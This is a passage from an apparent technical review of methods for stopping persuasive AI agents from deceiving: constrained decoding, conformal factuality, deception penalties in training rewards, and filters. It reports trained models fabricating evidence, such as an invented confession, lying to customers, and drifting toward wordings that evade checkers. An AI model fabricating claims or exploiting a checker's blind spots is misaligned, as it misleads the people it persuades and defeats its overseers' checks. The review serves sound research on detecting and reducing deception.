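Under exact restriction, A's share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or 47 per cent. Masking leaves it at 90 per cent, because A can still lead to a permitted ending, so the mask doesn't block it at the first step. Once the model has written A, the mask forces it into one of the few permitted endings. If A is "Studies show" and the usual continuation is an invented statistic, the agent will still open with "Studies show" nine times in ten, then finish with something it would rarely have written there without the mask.

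*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact rule, which is to multiply each candidate token's probability by *c*, the chance that the model would produce a permitted text if it continued freely from that token. Masking in effect replaces *c* with 1 whenever it is above zero. Calculating *c* exactly is not feasible for a language model because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

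Park and colleagues demonstrated the damage with a simple task. Mixtral-8x7B succeeds about 90 per cent of the time when asked for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. Under masking, the model's strings ended in 1 only 30 per cent of the time. Whenever the model began with 0, the grammar forced it to produce 00000, which ends in the wrong digit.

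Rejection sampling would avoid this distortion, but it becomes impractically slow when most drafts break the rule. In the A and B example, 19 per cent of drafts pass, so it takes about five draws. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper corrections:

- Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability each mask removed. It uses these records to improve its estimates of *c*, so repeated samples for the same prompt approach the exact distribution. A single sample gains nothing.
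- Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, propose changes to a permitted text and accept or refuse each change according to the model's own probabilities. Every intermediate text is permitted, and the process converges on the exact distribution.
- *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) includes a procedure that develops several partial texts in parallel, gives each a weight that corrects for the masking, and concentrates on those with the highest weights.
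- Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate *c*, using 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar. Their outputs were four to five times closer to the exact distribution than masking's, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model while the constraint is in force.

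These results come mostly from program code, database queries and similar formal languages, where software can check whether an unfinished line can still be completed validly. There is no similar test for the truth of persuasive text. "Our nurses vaccinated 4,000 children in" could become true or false with the next word, so a checker can judge little until the sentence is complete. The charity could use constrained decoding for prices, dates and product names, but it would still need another way to check the claims its sentences make.

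### Conformal factuality

Developers cannot tell from any of these procedures how often false claims get through. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to choose that rate in advance. The method removes the least certain claims from each answer until the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent.

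First, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. Each claim receives a confidence score. The best-performing practical score came from having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. The method deletes claims that score below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new answer. In one example, the method removed the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

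The guarantee comes from how the method sets the threshold. People first label every claim in the answers to *n* example questions. Each question's safe threshold is the lowest one at which, and above which, every surviving claim is correct. For a permitted error rate α, the method sorts these *n* values and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, this is the 90th smallest value. If the next question is of the same kind as the examples, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the selected threshold is high enough 90 per cent of the time.

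Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers in each of three datasets. For biographies, where GPT-4 made many errors, the share of answers with no false claim rose from roughly 25 per cent to 80 per cent, with about half of the claims deleted. For questions typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with about a quarter of the claims deleted. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth of the claims.

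The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption could easily fail for a persuasive agent. Donors may begin asking about a scandal that none of the examples covered, or the developers may retrain the agent after setting the threshold. Training on belief shift also creates a problem for the scoring method. Counting repeated claims works when a model's guesses vary from one answer to the next, but an agent that has learned a successful fabrication may repeat it in all five answers. Labelling new examples from the retrained agent would restore the guarantee, but the threshold would probably have to be so high that little text would remain. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the method can return an empty answer.

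Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across questions and sets of examples. A 10 per cent error rate could mean almost no errors about vaccination and many about finances. With so few labelled answers, the rate achieved also varied between sets of examples, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, the method judges each claim separately, so it could delete a qualification and keep the statement that needed it.

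*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) replaces deletion with sampling from the model's policy, restricted to answers whose claims score above a threshold. Rejection sampling with the same threshold would give the same distribution. At the chosen level of factuality, its answers were more useful than those left by deletion, especially where claims depended on one another. As before, the difficulty is estimating *Z* from samples, which becomes unreliable when the model hardly ever writes an answer that passes.

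### Checking in marketing and sales

Commercial systems often check the finished text and also restrict the material that goes into it. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop that writes advertisements from live product data, then checks them with fixed rules and a language-model evaluator. Live data matters because prices can change from one day to the next. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) use a library of prepared scripts to guide a telemarketing agent at every turn. This reduces the model's need to invent facts, but guidance alone can't prevent it from doing so.

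The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from property listings. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a home's recorded details, predicts which attractive features they justify (such as "bright room"), and emphasises those that matter to the individual buyer or are rare in the area. About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each compared ten pairs of descriptions. On Elo, the chess rating system, the AI agent's descriptions scored 1318, plain GPT-4o's 1052 and professional estate agents' 947. A version of the agent without personalisation scored 1151.

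Wu and colleagues also report that the agent won 70 per cent of its comparisons with the professionals. Their Elo formula predicts 89 per cent from the gap in ratings, so the ratings probably overstate the agent's lead. Either figure shows that an agent working from recorded facts can write attractive copy.

The experiment's accuracy check came after the descriptions had been written and didn't block any of them. GPT-4o and human reviewers compared the text with recorded details such as price and number of bathrooms. The agent was more faithful than the professionals on details that had to be exact, partly because the professionals rounded, as in "nearly 2,000 ( 1,828) sqft". The two were comparable on details that could be approximate. But the check didn't cover the predicted features, and the model that predicted them was right only 69 per cent of the time on listings it had not seen. A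 description could therefore pass with the correct floor area and still call a dark room bright. The descriptions relied on these features to persuade, so the agent had the most incentive to exaggerate the claims that weren't checked.

Some measures of compliance can hide falsehoods that screening misses. *RELATE* (2026), a study from a large advertising platform, describes an earlier model that the platform trained partly on advertisements with high click rates, relying on processing after generation to enforce the rules. The study's compliance rate is the share of texts that the platform's automated screening approves. If a platform blocks every text that its screening rejects, its published texts will score 100 per cent on this measure, however many falsehoods they contain. An independent audit of sent messages is more informative.

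*Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports results from a field trial with real shoppers. Its sales agent, Javo, made unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of audited turns, compared with 0.56 per cent for an agent built on a frontier model. Javo made no unauthorised offers and the other agent made three. Customers returned 4.0 per cent of orders with Javo and 4.1 per cent with no agent, which gives no sign that Javo was selling through false promises. These figures don't isolate the effect of checking messages before they are sent, but the trial's error limits reflect what a checker can realistically enforce. The trial tolerated no unauthorised offers, which software can compare with a list of permitted discounts, but allowed unsupported claims in up to 1 per cent of turns.

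## Penalising deception in the training reward

A reward penalty lowers the agent's training score whenever the checker detects deception. Whether the agent can still score higher by lying depends largely on the size of the penalty and the checker's accuracy.

### The formula, and when lying still pays

In its simplest form, the penalised reward is

reward = belief shift − λ × (number of detected violations).

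The second term counts the checker's verdicts of deception, so the agent receives no penalty for a lie the checker misses and the same penalty for a false alarm as for a detected lie. If belief is measured from 0 to 100 and the penalty weight λ is 5, one detection cancels a five-point shift in belief.

In the first section's hypothetical example, the donor's willingness to give rose by 15 points after a true statement and by 19 after an invented statistic, so the invention gained 4 extra points. If the checker detects the invention with probability *p*, the average penalty is λ*p*, so lying still earns more reward than telling the truth whenever the gain is greater than λ*p*.

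Illustrative average rewards when λ is 5:

| Chance of detection | Average penalty | Reward for the invention | Reward for the true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 14.5 | 15 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 15.5 | 15 |
| 0% (a blind spot) | 0 | 19 | 15 |

In the middle row, raising λ to 6 would make honesty the better choice again. No value of λ helps in the bottom row. False alarms also weaken the penalty, because honest messages are then sometimes penalised too. If the checker flags the true statement with probability *f*, the expected penalties for the two messages differ by only λ(*p* − *f*). With λ at 5, a 90 per cent chance of catching the invention and a 20 per cent chance of flagging the true statement, that difference is 3.5 points, and the invention earns more reward than the true statement.

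The way developers count violations matters as much as λ. Suppose the checker gives one yes-or-no verdict per message and has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching each invented claim. The first invented claim adds an average penalty of 4.5 points. A second raises the chance of a flag only from 90 to 99 per cent, so it adds just 0.45 points, and the agent has little incentive to avoid further inventions in the same message. If each invented claim were counted separately, the second would also add 4.5 points.

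A penalty also has little effect on a model that almost never writes honest messages, however large λ is. Many of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. If those responses each contain one detected fabrication, the penalty lowers every score equally, so the differences between the scores stay the same.

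### Choosing the penalty weight

Developers can fix λ by hand before training, but they usually have to guess how much more persuasive a lie will make the model, and this may change as the model improves. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots to avoid unsafe actions, treats sensitivity to a hand-picked weight as the main drawback of a fixed penalty.

The alternative is to choose an acceptable rate of violations and let the training procedure find λ. This is the Lagrangian method, named after a standard technique for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. After each batch of messages, the program updates the weight:

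new λ = old λ + step size × (measured violation rate − target rate),

and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. Suppose the target is 5 per cent, the step size is 10 and λ starts at zero. If the checker flags 45 per cent of the first batch, λ rises to 4. If it flags 15 per cent of the next, λ rises to 5. If the rate then drops to 3 per cent, λ eases back to 4.8. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls λ a "dynamic penalty weight".

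The method controls the measured rate, so its results depend on whether the checker's average is accurate. If the target is 5 per cent, a checker that never raises false alarms but catches only 60 per cent of violations will measure 5 per cent when the true rate is 8.3 per cent, and λ will stop rising. The example checker in the second section, by contrast, wrongly flagged 5 per cent of true claims, so with a target of 4 per cent of claims, λ would keep rising even if the agent never said anything false.

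*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports a case of this second kind. Its researchers trained models that handle images and text to decline harmful requests, with one limit on harmful answers and another on refusals. One automatic scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points. The weight on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the true rate of excessive refusal was about 2 per cent, and harmful answers fell only to 7.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO. A scorer may rank responses well and still get the average wrong. The ranking is enough for a fixed λ, but the Lagrangian method also needs an accurate average.

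### Training a prosecutor on belief shift alone

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test of the formula for persuasion, fixing λ at 0.3 and reporting no other positive value. They turned 1,221 Old Bailey trials into three-round games. In each round, a model playing the prosecutor reads the closed list of evidence and writes an argument of about 500 words. A second model, playing the juror, sees the argument but not the list and reports a probability of guilt. A neutral juror starts at 50 per cent and a stubborn one at 10 per cent.

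The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models trained on 1,121 of the games. Their first reward was the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. After 100 training steps, the average belief shift with stubborn jurors had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The largest possible shift from a starting belief of 0.10 is 0.90, so these prosecutors were winning nearly every case.

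They won with a great deal of invented evidence. With stubborn jurors, fabrications rose to the more than six per game mentioned in the first section, and almost every game came to contain at least one. With neutral jurors, 73 per cent of games did. The stubborn juror's demands probably explain the difference, since the real evidence often couldn't meet them. In one trial over a stolen bag of clothes, the juror objected that the prosecution had neither an eyewitness to the theft nor a confession. In the next round, the prosecutor, which had been instructed to be honest about what it presented, produced the invented handwritten confession described in the second section.

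Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to find out which tactics the reward favoured. They measured how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. Fabrication, misrepresentation of real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe) had some of the strongest associations, as did some legitimate strategies, including plain logical argument. The reward gave the model no reason to prefer honest strategies to deceptive ones.

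Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for inaccurate claims among human listeners. The difference may be partly due to the simulated juror's instructions, which say that the prosecutor may present only part of the evidence but that whatever it presents is "always true". The juror therefore has little reason to doubt a surprise confession. This juror is more like a donor who trusts a charity's figures, so the game probably rewards fabrication more than a conversation with a suspicious buyer would.

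### Instructions and demonstrations wore off

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the problem without changing the reward, by giving the prosecutor definitions of 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the definitions lowered the average number of forbidden strategies per game by 6.2 per cent for the 4B model and 13.8 per cent for the 8B model.

They then added clean demonstrations, fine-tuning each model on 614 games in which the auditor (the study's checker) found no forbidden strategy. Demonstrations that each model wrote itself brought the reductions to 19.2 and 27.2 per cent. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger commercial model, brought them to 45.1 per cent for the 4B model but only 16.4 per cent for the 8B model.

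Further training on belief shift alone quickly eroded these gains, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat less deceptive than the others at the same stage. In its written reasoning, one prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies and promised to avoid false claims, but its argument then relied on a letter with a date and a history of verification that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

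### What the penalty changed

The penalised reward subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy that the auditor found in a game. Four of the 11 kinds distort the facts: fabrication, misrepresentation, rumour and false promises. The other seven are coercive and include threats, speaking as though for the court, and misstating the burden of proof. The auditor gave one yes-or-no verdict per kind, so six fabrications drew the same penalty as one. If detection were certain, a first fabrication would increase the reward only if it raised the juror's belief in guilt by more than 30 percentage points.

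Changes after 200 training steps with the penalty, from Wei and colleagues:

| Model and starting point | Kinds of forbidden strategy per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, instructions only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, instructions only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The passage reporting these falls gives no baseline. The most natural reading is that each figure compares the model with itself before reinforcement learning, because the same passage describes belief shift as improving. The baseline could instead be the model trained on belief shift alone, which used at least 25 per cent more kinds of forbidden strategy than the original. In that case the penalty achieved less than it appears to. If the original model scored 100 and the unpenalised one 125, a fall of 56.7 per cent from 125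 would leave 54, only 46 per cent below the original.

The baseline also affects how much of the fall in the third row is due to the penalty. The GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations had already removed 45.1 per cent of forbidden strategies from the 4B model's games. If the 72.1 per cent fall includes that reduction, the penalty roughly halved what was left.

Models trained with the penalty still became more persuasive, but by less. Without a penalty, belief shift rose by 76 per cent for the 4B model and 132 per cent for the 8B model. If the table's percentages are measured from similar baselines, the penalised models gained between a fifth and two-fifths as much, despite training for twice as many steps. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gains of the models given only instructions to limited exploration of effective honest strategies. This fits how GRPO works, since it can reinforce only the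 honest arguments that a model sometimes writes, and the demonstrations supplied some good ones. Demonstrations written by the models themselves gave little lasting advantage.

Most of the reduction in misconduct came from less coercion. Distortion proved harder to remove, so the headline percentages overstate the effect on truthfulness. A prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to conclude by changing its wording, but to stop fabricating it has to keep every detail within the evidence and lose the material that made it persuasive. Giving a single verdict for each kind of misconduct probably made distortion even harder to remove, because cutting six fabrications to two earned almost no extra reward. The percentages in the table count kinds of misconduct, so they don't show how many invented claims remained.

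The prosecutor may also have fabricated evidence because it couldn't tell its inventions from the record. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a second training task, in which the model labelled statements as true or false evidence. The examples included its own past inventions, real evidence items, paraphrases, and real items with one detail altered. The model became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used forbidden strategies about as often as before, so recognising fabrication was evidently not enough to prevent it while the reward still favoured it. Penalties improved the model's conduct without significantly improving its ability to detect fabrication.

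### One model as juror, auditor and evaluator

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, supplied the verdicts for the penalty and measured the final results. This makes the fall in misconduct hard to interpret. If training taught a prosecutor to word its distortions in a way the model misses when auditing, they would go unpenalised and uncounted in the final evaluation, but the juror would still hear them.

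Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misconduct. This makes it less likely that the prosecutors had merely learned the quirks of one juror. Changing the juror doesn't test whether they had learned the quirks of the auditor, though. A second auditor that took no part in training would be a better test of that.

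The study's human check offers some protection. As the second section explained, reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of the auditor's verdicts across 30 games, having seen those verdicts first. The games came from the two original models and from two penalised models that had trained against the auditor for 100 steps. None came from the 200-step models that produced the main results, which had twice as long to find the auditor's weaknesses. The sample is also small. If 15 of the 30 games came from penalised models, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding no hidden deception in them even if the true rate were 18 per cent.

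Even a larger check of this kind would test only for the 11 listed kinds of misconduct. The permitted strategies include "framing", which covers emphasising one side of a matter, and none of the forbidden ones covers leaving out evidence. A true but misleading statement could therefore count as legitimate persuasion.

The stolen bag case shows how this might happen. Wei and colleagues print the first two rounds of a penalised model's argument in the same case. The model no longer uses the confession and argues from real evidence, raising the juror's belief in guilt from 10 to 82 per cent. Neither round mentions Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had put the bag on her own bed and didn't know how it reached the back room. A prosecutor in a real trial could leave that testimony for the defence to raise, but this game has no defence. The study's rules don't treat the omission as misconduct, and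 nobody can say how far it misled the juror, because nobody knows whether the defendant was guilty.

### Penalising the listener's false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues used games in which the truth is known, so they could base the training reward on what the listener ends up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, adds up the distance between the truth and the listener's belief for every relevant fact, before and after the conversation:

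belief misalignment = (error after − error before) / number of messages from the agent.

For example, suppose a house has a garage but is not large, and a buyer initially gives each feature a 50 per cent chance. The total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller's two messages raise the buyer's belief that the house is large to 90 per cent and don't change the belief about the garage, the error rises to 1.4 and the misalignment is 0.2.

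The formula has weaknesses as a training target. If the seller also convinces the buyer that there is a garage, the error about the garage falls to 0.1, the total returns to 1 and the misalignment is zero. The harmless truth about the garage offsets the lie about size, even if the buyer cared only about size. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, padding a conversation also lowers the score. Two extra messages of small talk would halve the original score from 0.2 to 0.1.

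Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in four kinds of dialogue: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two parties dividing a set of items. Language models played both sides, and the listener was not told to be suspicious. Average misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was highest for the charity worker (0.51) and lowest for the parties dividing items (0.36).

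The researchers tried to reduce deception only in the house-viewing task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods, including PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad.

Selected results for the house-viewing task, from Abdulhai and colleagues:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
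| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, low deception only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. This compares the PPO model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, but the researchers started from a different version. Compared with that starting model, the reduction is 74 per cent. It would be 70 per cent using the score of 0.37 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same model and task. The effect is large on any of these baselines, but it concerns one task and one small model.

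It is also unclear how far the result supports using a deception penalty on persuasive agents. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a reward that combines task success with a deception penalty, but they label their best model as trained for minimum deception, and only a KTO model as trained for both aims. If the label is accurate, the best model had no reward for getting the buyer to the viewing, and so nothing to gain by lying. In that case, the result shows that reinforcement learning can lower belief misalignment, but not what happens when the two aims conflict. The KTO model trained for both aims reached 0.29, about the same as the KTO model trained for low deception alone.

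The PPO model's task reward was 0.40, down from 0.52. The KTO model trained only for task success also scored 0.40, so the drop may have come from something in the training other than the penalty on deception, perhaps the method or the data. Simple fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52. Scores varied widely between dialogues, so small differences in the table mean little.

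As in the Old Bailey study, the measure of success was the same quantity that training lowered. Human ratings of dialogues from all four tasks supported belief misalignment as a measure, but they did not test how honest the trained seller was.

### An experiment where most rewards had little effect

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases in which a company would profit by denying customers what they are owed or by collecting money from them that they don't owe. The main test counts only if the agent first correctly answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, which rules out most honest mistakes. In the main test, the agent talks to a simulated customer under private instructions that press it to protect the company's money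 but never tell it to lie.

Some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, almost never lied in this situation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made false claims in 51 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval, 44 to 58), and the researchers chose it for their main training experiments. They used one reward that depended on the outcome, such as whether the customer received the refund, and another that depended on whether GPT-5.1, the study's checker, judged that the agent had lied.

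Share of cases with a lie after training towards honesty, from the same study:

| Reward and training method | Before | After | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, fine-tuning on the best attempts | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 points |
| Outcome, DPO | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Outcome, GRPO | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
| Lie verdict, fine-tuning on the best attempts | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
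| Lie verdict, DPO | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better one more probable than the worse. The two starting figures, 51 and 47 per cent, come from separate tests of the same untrained model, so differences of a few points can easily be due to chance. Only the first row shows a clear improvement. When the researchers reversed the aim and rewarded the company's preferred outcome or lying itself, they found no clear increase either.

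The one clear effect of training on the lie verdicts was that the agent's lies succeeded more often. In conversations with no pressure to protect the company's money, the success rate of lies rose from 41 per cent to 76 or 77 per cent. A lie counted as successful if the customer didn't detect it and, in most kinds of case, didn't get what they were owed. The rate rose whether the reward favoured honesty or deception, so the likely cause is the dialogues used for fine-tuning. The intervals are wide, but the result is a reason not to judge a penalty only by how often the agent lies.

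These results contradict those of Wei and colleagues less directly than they might seem to, because no model in the study trained on belief shift minus a penalty. The training was also light. It adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the GRPO runs lasted 50 steps, compared with 200 for the penalised prosecutors. The researchers warn that heavier training might produce effects that theirs did not. However, their checker was better validated against human judgement. Two annotators labelled 60 items without seeing its verdicts, and it agreed with their consensus 93 per cent of the time.

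The only reward that clearly reduced lying favoured conversations in which the customer got what they were owed, regardless of what the agent said. An agent that grants a refund has no need to invent a reason for refusing it. Developers of a persuasive agent can't remove the motive to lie so easily, because they still want the listener to donate, vote or buy. But they could reward a later outcome that false claims tend to make less likely, such as the customer keeping what they bought.

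## How each method changes the model's behaviour

A standard result in reinforcement learning gives a formula for the policy that training would produce if it ran to completion. We can use it to calculate how a reward penalty affects each kind of message, then compare that with the effect of a filter, a hard output constraint that discards every draft the checker flags and draws another. Real training stops before completion, and some of the most important differences between the two methods appear when it does.

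### The pull towards the starting model

Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone. If they did, and one message earned more than any other, the best possible policy would be to write that message every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They point out that it would happen even if the reward measured exactly what the developers wanted. To prevent it, developers usually have training maximise

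average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far apart two policies are. For each message, it takes the ratio of the message's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over the messages the trained model writes. The result is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

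Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under this objective gives each message *m* a probability proportional to

π₀(*m*) × exp(reward(*m*) / β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. The proof is short. Call this best policy π*. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into a constant minus β × KL(new policy, π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the new policy equals π*.

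Each message therefore starts from its original probability, and each increase of β in its reward multiplies its odds by *e*, or about 2.7. If a message's reward varies by chance, for example because the checker sometimes misses it, the formula uses its average reward.

### When a penalty and a filter give the same policy

If the checker is perfect, a penalty of λ multiplies the weight of every deceptive message by exp(−λ/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. As λ grows, this factor shrinks towards zero, and the policy approaches the one that persuasion training alone would have produced, restricted to the messages that pass and rescaled so their probabilities add up to 1.

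A filter produces the same distribution, for the reasons given earlier in the discussion of rejection sampling. Developers could train two models from the same starting point with the same β, one on belief shift alone and the other with a very large penalty. If they filter the first model's output, the two systems will send the same messages at the same rates.

Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a dialogue system must never curse but should otherwise behave normally. They treat training and filtering as two ways to approximate the same target, and separate the choice of target from how well each method approximates it. A blind spot in the checker is an error in the target, so neither method can correct it. The methods differ because penalties are finite, the checker makes random errors, and training never reaches the optimum.

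### An example with three kinds of message

Suppose a fundraising agent can write honest messages, fabricated ones, and misleading ones in which every statement is true. Before training, these make up 60, 20 and 20 per cent of its messages. The three kinds shift the donor's belief by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.2. Training on belief shift alone multiplies their relative weights by *e*², *e*⁴ and *e*³, which makes fabrication the most common kind of message.

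The developers then add a checker that catches 90 per cent of fabrications and none of the misleading truths. The outcome depends on whether the checker misses fabrications at random or always misses the same tenth.

Illustrative shares of the messages that reach the donor, calculated from the formula:

| Case | Honest | Fabricated | Misleading but true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% |
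| Persuasion training alone | 23% | 56% | 21% |
| Perfect checker for fabrications, filter or very large penalty | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Random misses, filter | 46% | 11% | 42% |
| Random misses, penalty of 1 | 52% | 1.4% | 47% |
| Blind spot, filter | 46% | 11% | 42% |
| Blind spot, penalty of 1 | 46% | 12% | 42% |

When misses are random, the penalty does much better. The filter checks each draft once, so a tenth of the fabricated drafts get through. During training, the agent writes similar fabrications many times and is penalised for nine in ten of them. The average reward for fabrication falls from 0.8 to −0.1, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 90. A penalty of about 0.51 would leave the same share of fabrications as the filter, and a smaller one would leave more.

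This advantage disappears when the misses form a blind spot. The penalty almost eliminates the fabrications that the checker can catch, but those in the blind spot still earn their full 0.8. The filter also lets through exactly those fabrications, so the two methods perform about equally well.

Misleading truths roughly double in every case, from 21 per cent of messages after persuasion training to between 42 and 48 per cent. Removing fabrications raises the shares of misleading and honest messages by the same proportion. The model sent one misleading message for every three honest ones before persuasion training and nearly equal numbers afterwards, and the checker leaves that ratio unchanged because it passes both kinds. If the charity had applied the same checker to the model before persuasion training, only 24 per cent of its messages would have been misleading truths and 2.4 per cent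 fabrications.

A penalty also magnifies false alarms. Suppose the checker misses some false messages at random, wrongly flags a fifth of honest messages because they contain many exact figures, and never flags misleading truths, which are vaguer. The false alarms reduce the honest share of messages from 46 to 41 per cent with the filter and from 52 to 28 per cent with the penalty. Misleading truths then make up 70 per cent of messages under the penalty. These percentages depend on the invented starting figures. Whatever those figures are, a filter reduces the weight of a kind of message in proportion to how often the checker flags it, whereas a penalty reduces it exponentially as that rate rises.

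### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an end point that training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats such limiting results as only suggestive of what happens in practice. It notes that an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

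The pull was very weak in the Old Bailey experiments, where Wei and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.01 and measured belief from 0 to 1. If that number played exactly the role of β, gaining 0.05 more belief would multiply an argument's odds by 148. With so weak a pull, how far the model changes depends mainly on how long training lasts and which arguments the model happens to try.

#### New wordings

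A weak pull can also make rare messages common. Suppose that, before training, one message in a million is a fabrication worded so that the checker never catches it, and that the penalty removes the other fabrications. With the rewards from the example, the formula then puts this wording at less than one message in 100,000 when β is 0.2, and at more than 99.9 per cent of messages when β is 0.01.

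Training can reinforce only what the model writes. A run that produces 100,000 messages has about a 10 per cent chance of including a one-in-a-million wording. The model is more likely to reach such a wording gradually. If a slightly vaguer version of a false claim sometimes escapes the penalty, training makes it more common, and still vaguer versions then appear more often. The behaviour that earns the highest reward may therefore be less honest than anything a short training run produces, and a longer run against the same checker may lose some of the honesty that a shorter one achieved.

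A filter applied only after training doesn't encourage this search, because the agent's wording never affected whether it received a reward. The filter lets through whatever deceptive messages the agent already happens to write in a form the filter can't detect.

#### Situations that nobody checked

The formula treats each situation separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns in one setting can appear in another. Wei and colleagues took the prosecutors they had trained on belief shift alone and tested them on Abdulhai and colleagues' house-viewing and nutrition dialogues, which were not part of the training. Both models fabricated substantially more claims than before training, and the larger model more than doubled its count.

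A filter used only in the courtroom game would have caught none of these claims. A penalty might offer some protection outside the setting where developers applied it, since honesty could carry over in the same way as fabrication. But the agent could equally learn to avoid fabrication only in situations like the penalised ones.

#### What the model recognises as false

The example also assumes that training changes only how often the agent fabricates. Wei and colleagues found that persuasion training made their models worse at recognising invented claims. They collected 100 fabrications from each of three stages of training and had the model from each stage judge all three sets. Fabrications from later stages were easier to recognise, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But on any one set, later versions of the model accepted more fabrications as true.

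This matters to developers who use the agent to check or rewrite its own drafts, because persuasion training would make the agent worse at checking while giving it more to catch. A separate model avoids the problem because that training doesn't alter it.

Training can also change how well a given kind of lie works. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning made agents' lies succeed more often but hardly changed the mix of techniques they used. A count of messages by type, like the one in the three-message example, would not have shown the higher success rate.

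### Removing the filter

A filter used only after training doesn't change the policy. In the example with random misses, the agent therefore still writes fabrications in 56 per cent of its drafts, although only 11 per cent of the messages that reach donors contain them. If a software fault disables the filter, or another team uses the same model in a product without it, the share of messages containing fabrications rises to 56 per cent. The penalised agent fabricates in 1.4 per cent of messages whether or not a checker is running.

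A reward penalty protects only against falsehoods that the checker could detect during training. If developers later discover a kind of falsehood the checker misses, they can add a rule to a filter the same day, but they have to retrain a penalised agent to change its behaviour.

### Using a filter during training

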